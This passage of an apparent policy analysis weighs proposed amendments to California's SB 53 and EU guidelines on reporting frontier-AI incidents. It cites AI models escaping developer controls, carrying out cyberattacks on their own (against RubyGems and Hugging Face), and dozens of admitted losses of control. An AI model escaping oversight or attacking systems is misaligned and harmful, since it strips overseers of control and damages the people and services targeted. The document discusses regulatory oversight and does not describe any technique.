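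Regulators can pass on only the reports they receive, and no sharing agreement can change that. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office, so the office had no report to pass on.

### Repairing SB 53

LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 would create more reports to share. LawAI's first priority is to base the reporting duty on events a developer can observe. A developer would report any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, escape from its controls, cyberattack a model carries out on its own, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Reporting would not depend on an injury or an estimate of catastrophic risk. The law would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting by refusing to look for them.

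The duty would apply to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including small ones, internal ones and those still in training. This would end the argument over whether the models that attacked Hugging Face were large enough. It would still leave out a company that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

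A definition this wide could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. If six developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number of losses of control that OpenAI has admitted to, Cal OES would receive 480. Reviewing them at two working days each would take about four full-time employees. California is large enough to afford that, but only if someone decides quickly which reports need more than two days. Developers could also report minor escapes in monthly batches.

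Ziosi and colleagues treat this sorting of reports as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out SB 53. Their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and officials check it. They think California needs more people who can evaluate models and more information about serious incidents, and they want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of them now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, so the group has ties to both the state and the AI industry.

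LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety. This looks inconsistent with its complaint that the current law relies on developers' private judgement. LawAI answers that the duty depends on what the developer believes, so the developer need not guess how an official would see the event. That is fair to the developer, but a developer that prefers not to report an event can decide it was minor. The clause is a useful addition to the list of observable events but would be weak on its own.

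Giving Cal OES the power to investigate may be the most valuable change. The office could demand records and testimony, order a developer to answer specific questions, and bring in experts to examine the developer's systems. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. SB 53 gives Cal OES none of these powers now.

Developers would reasonably worry about answering the same questions for several governments. California could reduce the repetition by accepting the root cause analysis that a developer writes for the AI Office and asking only about what it leaves out.

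These amendments would close more gaps than any other proposal that doesn't create a new regime. They would also make American incident reporting less dependent on a single definition until New York and Illinois copied them. Copying would spread any mistakes as well as the benefits. LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES add new kinds of incident by regulation, which would make omissions easier to correct. But the July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace all of this, whereas a federal floor would leave the stricter parts in force.

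The EU could fix its rules more quickly, because the Commission can amend its guidelines without new legislation. LawAI wants the Commission to confirm that serious incidents include attacks by models, and to say when near misses count. LawAI also suggests extending the duty to internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, although it doubts whether the Act allows this.

LawAI also suggests that the European Commission could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and respond with monitoring before fines. The idea comes from aviation, where a person who reports a safety problem can gain some protection from punishment. A careless company could abuse this by filing reports to gain leniency. The Commission could limit that risk by protecting prompt reports of honest mistakes and withdrawing the protection from a developer that lets the same failure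 happen twice.

Even with these repairs, Australia would have had no right to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal. Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. California or the EU could require a developer to notify the government of the country where an incident happened, which would help countries without their own frontier AI laws.
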